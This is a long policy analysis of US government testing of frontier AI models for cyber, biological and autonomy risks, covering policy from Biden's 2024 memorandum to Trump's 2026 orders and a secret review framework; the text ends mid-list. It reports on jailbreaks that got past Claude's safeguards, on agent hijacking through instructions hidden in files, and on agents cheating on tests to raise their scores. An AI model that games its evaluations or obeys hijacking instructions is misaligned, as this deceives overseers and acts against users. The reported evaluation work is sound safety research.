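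A budget office document from the same month is harder to interpret. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, budget director Vought (2025) set new rules for agencies' use of AI but exempted national security systems, explaining in a footnote that other policies govern them. He gave three examples: a Defense Department strategy, a set of intelligence-community principles and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. He didn't mention the memorandum or its companion framework, although they were the newest and most directly relevant policies. The omission has no legal effect, because he introduced the list with "such as", but it suggests that the White House wasn't keen to remind agencies of Biden's rules.

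The AI Action Plan, published that July, doesn't mention the memorandum at all.

By early 2026 White House officials were working on a replacement for Biden's memorandum. *White House AI memo hits issues driving Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026), a Bloomberg report of 30 April carried in ThePrint, described a draft that had been "in the works for months". Like the rescission clause, the draft is strong evidence that officials regarded the memorandum as legally in force until 5 June 2026, but much weaker evidence that anyone was still enforcing it.

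### The 2025 forecast and its outcome

Shaw's January 2025 forecast for the Institute for Law & AI seems to match the wording of the plan well, but it matches the legal record only partly.

The part about bias mostly concerned the government's own use of AI. Shaw expected Trump to cut "discrimination and bias" from the nine risk categories that national security agencies had to monitor, and thought he might also repeal or revise M-24-10, the budget office's rules for other agencies. Vought replaced M-24-10 within three months but kept instructions to protect civil rights and mitigate unlawful discrimination. No public amendment changed the risk categories for national security agencies before the whole memorandum ceased to apply.

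Shaw thought the voluntary testing provisions might survive, but also warned that the entire memorandum could be repealed if advocates of deregulation prevailed, or if the White House found it easier to repeal everything and rewrite the parts it wanted. Something close to that happened, and the bias and testing clauses lost legal force on the same day.

Shaw was more accurate about motive. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the fact sheet for the new memorandum, the White House objects that Biden's version burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. Neither objection concerns testing models for weapons risks. The testing tasks seem to have been dropped because they were in the same document as things the White House disliked. Shaw had hedged enough that almost no outcome would have refuted the forecast outright,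 but anyone who took it to mean that Trump would remove the bias clauses and keep the testing clauses would have been wrong.

### The rescission

Section 3(f) of Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The White House didn't define "associated guidance". The phrase most obviously covers the companion framework on how national security agencies govern their own AI, which fulfils section 4.2 of Biden's memorandum, according to AGORA's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. A broader reading would include any guidance that Commerce had written for developers under subsection 3.3(e). The narrower reading is more natural, since NSPM-11 deals with national security agencies and Trump didn't address it to the commerce secretary.

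He addressed it to fifteen officials, including the secretaries of defense (titled "secretary of war" in the document), energy, homeland security and the treasury. The list omits the heads of Commerce, Health and Human Services, and the National Science Foundation, which all had tasks in the testing section of Biden's memorandum.

The rescission ended the six tasks the president had given the Commerce centre and did not replace them. NSPM-11 leaves intact whatever authority agencies have by law, so the centre could go on testing models with their developers' consent, and the plan's recommendation still supported it. But its director could no longer cite a president's order when asking for money or another agency's help.

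Much of the new memorandum, NSPM-11, reads as a response to a dispute over how the military uses AI. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 requires agencies to buy from several vendors and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. It also bars companies from disabling or altering, without the government's approval, a system that the military relies on. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, and the permitted grounds include "test and evaluation arrangements", so an agency that dropped a developer could still ask to keep testing its models.

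### Suitability testing and misuse testing

NSPM-11 contains a good deal about testing, but this does not mean that Biden's programme survived. Subsection 3.3(d) of Biden's memorandum separates tests of whether an AI system is fit for the government to use from tests of what other people could do with it. Agencies considering a system for national security use were responsible for testing its suitability, and the White House specified that the Commerce centre's responsibilities "do not extend" to that work. The centre was to test for dangerous capabilities, along with the classified testers at the NSA and the Energy Department.

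Suppose an army laboratory wants a chemistry assistant. Suitability testers would check whether the model answers accurately, copes with unfamiliar problems and resists tampering by intruders. Misuse testers would check whether it could help a stranger make a poison. High accuracy would appeal to the laboratory but worry the misuse testers. The phrase "pre-deployment testing" also has two meanings, because an agency deploys a model by putting it into service, while a developer deploys one by releasing it to the public.

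These two kinds of testing are easy to confuse. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in his half of *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, co-written with Horowitz, that Biden routed frontier-model testing through NIST whereas Trump's approach "brings testing in-house". But subsection 3.3(d) already made the national security agencies responsible for testing the systems they meant to use. NSPM-11 expands that work and doesn't transfer Commerce's misuse testing to anyone.

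These are the clauses of NSPM-11 that bear on testing:

| Clause | Instruction | Who | Due | Kind of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(c) | Test and validate the AI that agencies adopt | National security agencies | Ongoing | Suitability |
| 4(b) | Plan for computing facilities, including an AI test range "for national security use cases" | White House science adviser and budget director | 3 September 2026 | Suitability |
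| 4(c) | Form partnerships with willing companies to secure advanced AI, possibly with joint red-teaming | Defense, Energy, national intelligence director, NSA | 3 October 2026 | Mainly protection of the models; misuse possible |
| 5(e) | Write a joint strategy on AI risk management and baseline security | Defense, national intelligence director, NSA | 3 October 2026 | Suitability and protection |
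| 5(f) | Submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | Defense through the NSA, national intelligence director | 3 October 2026 | Mainly suitability |

Section 4(c) is the provision most likely to preserve a programme against misuse. It brings together the NSA's AI Security Center and the Energy Department, which had the classified cyber and nuclear tasks under Biden, and lets them run red-team exercises with developers. But its stated purpose is to "help secure" American AI, including against malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. The White House defined "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, which covers defending the model but not preventing misuse by its users. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the clause similarly,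 as work with industry to make data centres and advanced AI more secure.

Still, a red team trying to break a model's safeguards may well learn what the model will do without them. Officials who wanted to test for weapons risks could probably do so within such a partnership, if the company agreed. But they would only be permitted to run these tests, whereas Biden had ordered their agencies to run them by a set date.

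Section 5(f) focuses more on suitability. Its methods are to cover "conformity verification" (checking that a system meets its specification) and "sustainment" (keeping it working over its service life), both terms that a buyer would use. Some of the methods might also help misuse testers, who face many of the same measurement problems, such as unreliable scoring. The officials were to submit the methods, at suitable levels of classification, to the White House science adviser and the national cyber director for review before publication "where appropriate", so some may never become public.

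The words "chemical", "biological" and "nuclear" don't appear in NSPM-11. Trump had signed a separate public order on cyber misuse, Executive Order 14409, three days earlier.

### The classified annex

Section 3(d) provided for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Biden's annex presumably ceased to apply on 5 June along with the rest of his memorandum, which could have left agencies without a classified annex for up to three months.

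Trump could have used the new annex to assign the Energy Department or the NSA the weapons-risk tests that his public text leaves out. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) makes a similar point about autonomous weapons and human oversight, where undisclosed details make it hard for outsiders to judge how the rules will change. The public presidential order to test models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks ended on 5 June 2026, but a secret one may have replaced it. Trump is less likely to have given the Commerce Department's centre a secret task, because he didn't send the memorandum to that department.

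## Commerce Department testing before and after the change of government

The Commerce centre's unclassified testing is the easiest part of the system for outsiders to follow, because the centre has published some of its results. The testing also depended less on the memorandum than the other programmes did. The centre announced its first agreements with AI companies eight weeks before Biden signed the memorandum, and revised versions of those agreements were still in effect a month before Trump rescinded the memorandum.

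### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the centre, then called AISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and with OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the centre would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The centre and the companies would also study how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The centre planned to suggest safety improvements together with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

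When the memorandum came out that October, MeriTalk described the centre as "ahead of the curve", since it already had the two agreements and had published a first draft of guidance for developers. The centre was already doing some of the work Biden ordered.

Biden's main addition was probably to define the centre's role within government. The agreements covered only the centre and the two companies, whereas the memorandum required every agency that tested AI models to send the centre its results. In August NIST had mentioned only "a range of risk areas", but Biden listed cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and system autonomy as risks to test for. He also set a minimum of two models and a deadline.

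Testing remained voluntary, so if both companies had withdrawn in November 2024, the centre could still have complied by requesting tests, even if none took place.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1

When Biden signed the memorandum, the centre and UK AISI had already finished their first joint test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released two days earlier, on 22 October 2024. They then tested o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Both times, they gave the developer their findings before the release and published them afterwards, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, each with a longer technical report.

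The two exercises had the same basic design. The American and British teams ran separate tests during a short period of access and compared the new model with several publicly available ones. Some tests were sets of questions, which another model usually marked and a person then checked. In others, the model worked as an agent. The testers gave it a task, a virtual computer and software tools, and it worked until it succeeded or reached a limit on the number of steps. Specialists also watched the models at work.

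For the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American team tested the model's cyber skills with Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions. Each puzzle requires exploiting a weakness to find hidden text. The model made ten attempts at every puzzle, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and the testers counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. This rule suits a security test because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked and try again. By this measure, o1 solved 45% of the puzzles and the best older model solved 35%. If each attempt counts separately, the gap shrinks to 35% against 30%. Three puzzles that only o1 solved all involved cryptography.

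| Test | Team | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking puzzles | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% = best human result) | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
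| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The results for Claude and o1 aren't directly comparable. Claude scored 57% in November for improving machine-learning models, but in December the best comparison model scored 49%, even though NIST listed the same version of Claude among the comparison models. The testers may have changed the tasks or left Claude out of that comparison.

One of o1's results also differs between the two publications. The technical report puts its score on the British apprentice-level tasks at 46%, equal to the best comparison model, while NIST's summary puts it at 36%, ten points behind that model. Anyone who read only the summary would think o1 was clearly worse at such tasks than a model already on sale.

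For biology, the American team used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, which PhD-level biologists had also answered. Without software tools, o1 did worse than the biologists in four of the five categories tested and about as well in the fifth, which involved reading tables from research papers. With tools for analysing DNA, it did almost as well as they did on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It also matched them on 33 questions about molecular cloning when the testers took its most frequent answer from twenty tries.

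US AISI remained uncertain how such scores translated into real-world risk. It suggested experiments to measure how much a model helps people attempting laboratory work. The British team didn't publish its biology results for either model.

The teams tested safeguards only on Claude, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. UK AISI routinely got past the safeguards, using some jailbreaks of its own. The American team tried publicly available jailbreaks, and most of them worked. In an appendix to the technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the automated grader that helped to score the answers.

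The British cyber tasks could show whether o1 would help a beginner but not whether it would help a foreign intelligence service, a serious limit for a national security programme. UK AISI ranks attackers' skill on six levels, from a technically minded non-expert to a well-resourced state. Most of its tasks for o1 were at the lowest two levels, only two were at the fourth, and none were at the levels for states. The institutes also warned against reading their results as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release.

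### Whether the two tests met the order

Biden had told the centre to "pursue" tests of at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days. The o1 test plainly counts, because OpenAI released the model on day 42. The Claude test seems to count too, though less clearly. The institutes finished it before the 180 days began, but the order sets a deadline and doesn't exclude earlier work. Even without that test, officials could claim to have "pursued" a second one if they had asked another company for access. The centre had therefore probably met this part of the order more than six weeks before Trump took office, although the deadline fell three months after.

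A third exercise from the same autumn doesn't count toward the total. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released. NIST said the aim was to learn how to run benchmarks jointly, and the institutes knowingly used some that were so easy that they couldn't distinguish good models from better ones.

The tests covered most of what Biden had listed. He asked for tests on biological "and/or" chemical weapons, so the institutes could leave out chemistry. The tests of whether a model could improve machine-learning models match his clause about models that develop other dangerous models. The institutes said they ran these tests because a model that is poor at hacking might still be good at building one that hacks well.

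The clause on autonomous malicious behaviour matches the two published exercises least closely. The models worked through hacking tasks without step-by-step help, but only because a tester had told them to. Neither exercise tested whether a model would cause harm without being asked to.

Specialists from the NSA and CISA reviewed records of o1's hacking attempts, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Homeland Security helped with biology. OpenAI confirmed in its system card, the document on safety testing that accompanies a new model, that the centre had tested a version of o1 before release.

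### Lutnick's instructions of June 2025

Lutnick renamed the centre on 3 June 2025 and gave it a new list of duties. The list, set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), overlaps heavily with the memorandum's instructions to the centre.

| Subject | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
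| Contact with companies | Government's primary contact for AI developers | Industry's primary contact in government |
| Unclassified testing | Lead it, before release | Lead it, with no mention of release |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Named | Named, as "demonstrable risks" |
| System autonomy | Named | Absent |
| Adversaries' AI systems | No separate task | Assess capabilities, adoption, vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence |
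| Guidance | Managing risks to safety, security and trustworthiness | Measuring and improving security |
| Reports to the president | At least yearly | Absent |
| Foreign regulation | No task for the centre | Guard against "burdensome" foreign rules for American technology |

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", but he kept the three weapons-related subjects that Biden had given the centre. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* described the centre at the time as one that would still write guidance and evaluate models but would support the administration's light regulatory approach.

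The word "demonstrable" may explain why autonomy was dropped. By 2025 it was easy to show a model solving a hacking puzzle, whereas a model escaping its operators' control was easier to dismiss as speculation. Lutnick gave no reason, though, and he introduced his three risks with "such as", so he didn't rule out work on others.

For the next year, Biden's memorandum still required the centre to test for autonomy, but the commerce secretary's list of priorities left autonomy out. Officials in that position usually follow whoever controls their budget.

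The additions on adversaries' systems appeared seven weeks before the White House published the plan, which uses much of the same wording, including "malign foreign influence". The centre had therefore begun moving towards examining foreign models before the plan recommended it.

### American models after the renaming

There is good evidence that the centre kept testing American models, but much less about what it found.

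After the renaming, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with the centre and UK AISI for about a year. The companies said the government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques in their models. The cooperation evidently continued through the change of president.

According to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for an advisory committee in March 2026, such agreements give the centre "privileged access" to models before and after release. The centre shares its results confidentially so that developers can improve their safeguards. The companies also waive their terms of service, which would otherwise prohibit the testers from trying to jailbreak the models. The slides list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA" (GSA is the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing). That could mean agreements with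 three AI companies or one with each kind of partner.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported a spokesperson's confirmation that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing" in updated form. The centre therefore had agreements with at least five companies, compared with two under Biden.

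NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, attributes the revised terms to Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. The terms include testing before release, which both the plan and Lutnick's statement had left out. Developers frequently provide the centre with versions of their models that have weakened or no safeguards.

The new terms also allow testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the unclassified testing that Biden assigned to the centre. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the centre chairs. Its members include the NSA, NIH and the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security.

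The three new agreements may not involve the same work. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* mentions joint tests of the company's frontier models but mostly describes developing better methods with NIST, including shared datasets and procedures. Microsoft named evaluating "high-risk capabilities" as a research topic under its separate British agreement.

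NIST also announced in May 2026 that the centre had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some on unreleased advanced models. This is the only public total, and it is hard to interpret. The preceding sentence in the announcement refers to tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", and the total may include all of them. NIST gave no starting date. If the count began with the August 2024 agreements, the centre averaged about two evaluations a month, a respectable pace for a small office. But one model tested for cyber, chemical and biological risks could count as one evaluation or three.

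The centre has published far less about these tests than it did in 2024. In early December 2026, its news list at NIST showed no report devoted to an American model's dangerous capabilities since the one on o1. UK AISI, by contrast, released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, which suggests that at least one American agency had access too.

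### Chinese models

The centre has been much more open about Chinese systems. By March 2026 it had published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models and a study of how far DeepSeek's models repeat Communist Party narratives. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, then Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In its March slides, NIST calls this programme "rapid-fire evaluation".

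Most of these models are open-weight, so the centre has no company secrets to protect. Publishing unflattering results about a competitor's product also fits the administration's wish to see American AI used abroad.

One such test, also run jointly with UK AISI, covered Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to make its weights available for download by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July, four days before that deadline, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

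One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network unaided once someone has given it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route through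 the network. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

The report also provides some of the best recent public evidence about American models. For the comparison, the institutes tested American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's help. Of the two most capable models, one completed the network attack in six of ten attempts and the other in seven. The results don't show how much of this testing the American team did, but the centre put its name to them.

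These evaluations carry out much of the plan's recommendation on adversaries' AI. They measure capability and political bias, and separate work on hijacking measures vulnerability to attack. NIST's March slides don't mention a search for backdoors, which would be harder to test for because testers wouldn't know the trigger.

### Autonomy and loss of control in practice

Biden's phrase "system autonomy" covers both how much a model can do without human guidance and any tendency to act against its operators' wishes. Researchers worry that such a tendency could lead to loss of control if people couldn't stop the model. A model could be very skilled without having this tendency, or have it but lack the skill for it to matter.

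The centre still measures models' ability to act autonomously, mostly in its cyber tests. "The Last Ones" tests autonomous hacking and is far harder than the puzzles used in 2024. The March slides also list automated tests of software engineering. In 2024 the institutes used similar tests to warn that models might soon develop other models, but NIST now lists them under general capabilities. Its national security tests cover the "cyber, chemical, and biological domains", with no mention of autonomy.

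Some of the centre's other research comes closer to the tendency. It published a study of how AI agents try to cheat on standard tests to get higher scores. This is unwanted behaviour that no attacker requested, although the stakes in a test are low. The centre also studies agent hijacking, in which an agent acts against its user because an attacker has hidden instructions in an email or file that the agent reads. To study hijacking, the centre built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files and wrote a program that searches for the most effective attacks.

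The centre has a research agreement with METR, which is known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete by themselves, so it could get help with autonomy tests. In late 2026 it also published key practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. These incidents could include a model breaking out of its test environment, but they could equally be ordinary security breaches.

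None of this is a named, published test for loss of control. That gap predates Lutnick's list, since the tests of Claude and o1 under Biden didn't include one either. Trump's officials dropped the subject from the centre's instructions before it had become an established part of the public tests.

### The misuse guidance that stayed a draft

The guidance for developers that Biden ordered was due on 22 April 2025, a date that JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI* also gives. The centre had already released a first draft of such a document, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024.

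The second draft appeared on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump's inauguration. The title page of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) still carries the name of Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary. The draft sets out voluntary practices for finding, measuring and reducing the risk that people will use a powerful model to cause serious harm. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes, which followed comments from more than 70 experts:

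- a new appendix on ways to measure misuse risk;
- long appendices on cyber risks and on chemical and biological risks;
- advice for developers of open models;
- advice for other companies in the AI supply chain;
- more emphasis on "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it.

The guidance includes much of what Biden had requested. Its appendices explain how to measure dangerous capabilities, and its advice covers every stage of a model's life. NIST's announcement doesn't mention one of the five topics he listed, the use of models to harass or impersonate people.

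Comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 closed on 15 March 2025, which left the centre 38 days to finish the document before the deadline. There is no sign that it ever finished. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert shows the end of the consultation as the latest event. NIST's March 2026 slides list three later documents in the same series, AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4, but not AI 800-1. In December 2026 the centre's news list still had only the second draft.

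Biden told the centre to "issue guidance", and the two public drafts arguably qualify, since developers could read and use them. But NIST labelled both as drafts. The memorandum required agencies that build biological or chemical models to follow the guidance only after its "publication", so if a draft didn't count, that duty never began.

The later documents help people measure models well but, unlike the 2025 draft, don't cover what developers should do about a dangerous result. AI 800-2, which NIST opened for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, aims to make benchmark results valid and reproducible. AI 800-3 covers statistics, and AI 800-4 covers how to monitor systems already in use.

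The closest thing to a successor for the measurement part is a draft the centre published in late 2026, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, which US AISI had wanted to measure after testing o1. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027, almost two years after the original guidance was due.

### Telling a completed test from an announced one

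Officials tend to describe agreements, plans and finished tests in similar language, so the kind of evidence matters more than the wording. The May 2026 announcement, for example, promises that the centre "will conduct" evaluations and claims that it "has completed" more than 40.

| Public evidence | Example | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report with methods and scores | o1, December 2024 | The test took place, and others can repeat the parts that use public questions |
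| Short report on a named model | Kimi K3, July 2026 | The test took place, but some methods and private questions are missing |
| Developer's own statement | OpenAI on o1 | Government testers had access to the model |
| Total without names | "More than 40" evaluations, May 2026 | Officials claim to have tested models, but nobody outside can check the number or depth |
| Agreement | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | The company has agreed to cooperate, but may not yet have supplied a model |

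A completed test should have a model name and version, a date and at least one result. For a test before release, the date the developer received the findings also matters, because findings that arrive the night before a launch are unlikely to change much. Confirmation from the developer is valuable because the company, which may want to look responsible, has a different reason to exaggerate from the centre, which may want to look active.

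On 11 May 2026, six days after the centre announced its three new agreements, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had removed the details from its site. The link first gave an error message and later redirected to the centre's own pages. The wording survived partly because NIST had emailed *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* to subscribers, which is a reason for outsiders to keep copies too. Removing a web page doesn't cancel an agreement, and NIST's March slides had already described similar access to models.

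A missing report is becoming weaker evidence that no test took place. The 2026 agreements allow classified testing, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that the government has also had a classified benchmarking process since June. The government could now put an American model through several rounds of tests before release without producing any of the evidence listed in the table.

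## Classified testing for offensive cyber capability

In subsection 3.3(f)(ii) of the memorandum, Biden gave the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to develop rapid classified testing of models' offensive cyber capability. The British hacking tasks of 2024 could not show whether o1 would help a foreign intelligence service. The NSA is better placed to find out because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and it can build tests from techniques and software flaws that it keeps secret.

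### Whether the NSA built the tests

There is little public evidence that the NSA developed the classified testing capability the memorandum required. It doesn't seem to have announced that it met the deadline, though Biden hadn't required it to publish anything. Its specialists helped with the Commerce centre's unclassified test of o1, and it belongs to the TRAINS taskforce, but it could have done both by lending a few experts, without any testing capability of its own. The AI Action Plan named only the Commerce centre for such work.

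Some later clues suggest that the capability was missing or incomplete in spring 2026. In a June order, Trump told the NSA and other agencies to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, but he used "expand" for an existing federal scheme for hiring cybersecurity specialists. The Congressional Research Service explained the order in July and compared its tasks with those in Executive Order 14110, but didn't mention the NSA's 2024 task. It also said it was unclear which organisations would do technical work such as developing the benchmarks. Saif Khan, who advised on emerging technology under Biden, complained to Politico of "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", according to PYMNTS.

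None of these clues is strong. A president can give an old programme a new description, congressional researchers work mostly from public documents, and Khan was criticising a rival administration from outside government. Outsiders would have trouble telling a working secret programme from a neglected order.

### What Trump ordered in June 2026

According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the process behind Executive Order 14409 began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the hacking ability of its Mythos model. Trump signed the order on 2 June. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up an arrangement that works roughly like this:

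1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the White House science adviser and the director of CISA.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold.
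4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can, among other things, strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30-day review comes before a model is released to trusted partners, although many press reports described it as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so a developer and the government could in theory agree never to release it more widely. The article also cites press reports that officials first planned on 90 days and cut the period to win over sceptical companies.

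The trusted partners serve a defensive purpose. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it before an attacker with a similar model exploits it. Trump therefore told CISA to help small banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The administration announced the clearinghouse in July as GOLD EAGLE.

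As written, the order gives the NSA director only the decision about the threshold and leaves judgements about individual models to "the Federal Government". The NSA would probably make those judgements too, since it runs the benchmarks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director does both, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments while the agencies keep the final say.

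Because the benchmarks are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the public won't be able to comment on them, as it usually can on federal standards. It also warns that foreign developers may hesitate to hand models to an American spy agency.

### The order and the memorandum compared

| Element | Memorandum, October 2024 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
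|---|---|---|
| Agencies in charge | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA director setting the threshold |
| Time allowed | 120 days | 60 days |
| Subject | Offensive cyber capability | "Advanced cyber capabilities" |
| Secrecy | Classified tests | Classified benchmarks, with no instruction to classify the access framework |
| Threshold | None | "Covered frontier model" |
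| Access to models | Voluntary, with no set period | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Results go to | Commerce centre, within 30 days | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
| Response to a dangerous model | Commerce centre warns the developer and suggests fixes | Government and developer choose who gets it first |
| Commerce centre's role | Leads unclassified testing and collects results | Not named; the agencies consult NIST's director |
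| Chemical, biological and nuclear risks | Separate tasks for other agencies | None |

The threshold is the most important addition. Under the memorandum, an alarming NSA test result would have led to a warning and perhaps some advice. The order instead puts the model into a category with its own release procedure, so the result can affect who may use the model and when.

Biden had made the Commerce centre the place where other agencies sent their findings, but Trump's order reduces that role by not requiring anyone to send it anything. The centre still has its own agreements with at least five developers, so a company may now deal with two sets of government testers. The order doesn't explain how they should divide the work.

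The arrangement doesn't cover chemical, biological or nuclear capability. None of those words appears in the order, and the threshold depends entirely on cyber capability. A model that gave excellent advice on making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the arrangement.

One possible way around this is for biologists or nuclear specialists to test the model as well, if the developer agrees. Trump didn't specify what the government may do with a covered model during the 30 days, apart from requiring suitable terms on confidentiality, use and intellectual property. The general-purpose models that are best at hacking are often strong in other sciences too, so many of the models worth testing might be covered anyway. But the order doesn't require agencies to do this extra testing.

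### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the official maintained the administration had met its deadline. White House staff went through the document with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that firms not invited to the meetings didn't know what was in the document.

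*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the vetting would not apply to open-weight models and would focus on the top products of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Biden's definition of a frontier model had no such exception. The exemption matters little while open models are well behind closed models at hacking, but if they catch up, the government will not get to examine them early, even though they are the hardest models to withdraw.

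Axios couldn't establish whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, it could hinder joint testing with UK AISI.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed requests on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It asked for the text of the framework, the participants and the legal authority behind it, and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the White House's cybersecurity and science offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

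The first release, from the science office in mid-September, was 132 pages long and almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) found little in it except that two officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

The same month Protect Democracy struck an agreement with the administration, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials still declined to produce the key documents. In a letter of 30 October they withheld all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total, and supplied only an index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the contents:

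- "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", seven pages, dated 31 July 2026;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cited as its record of the legal authority;
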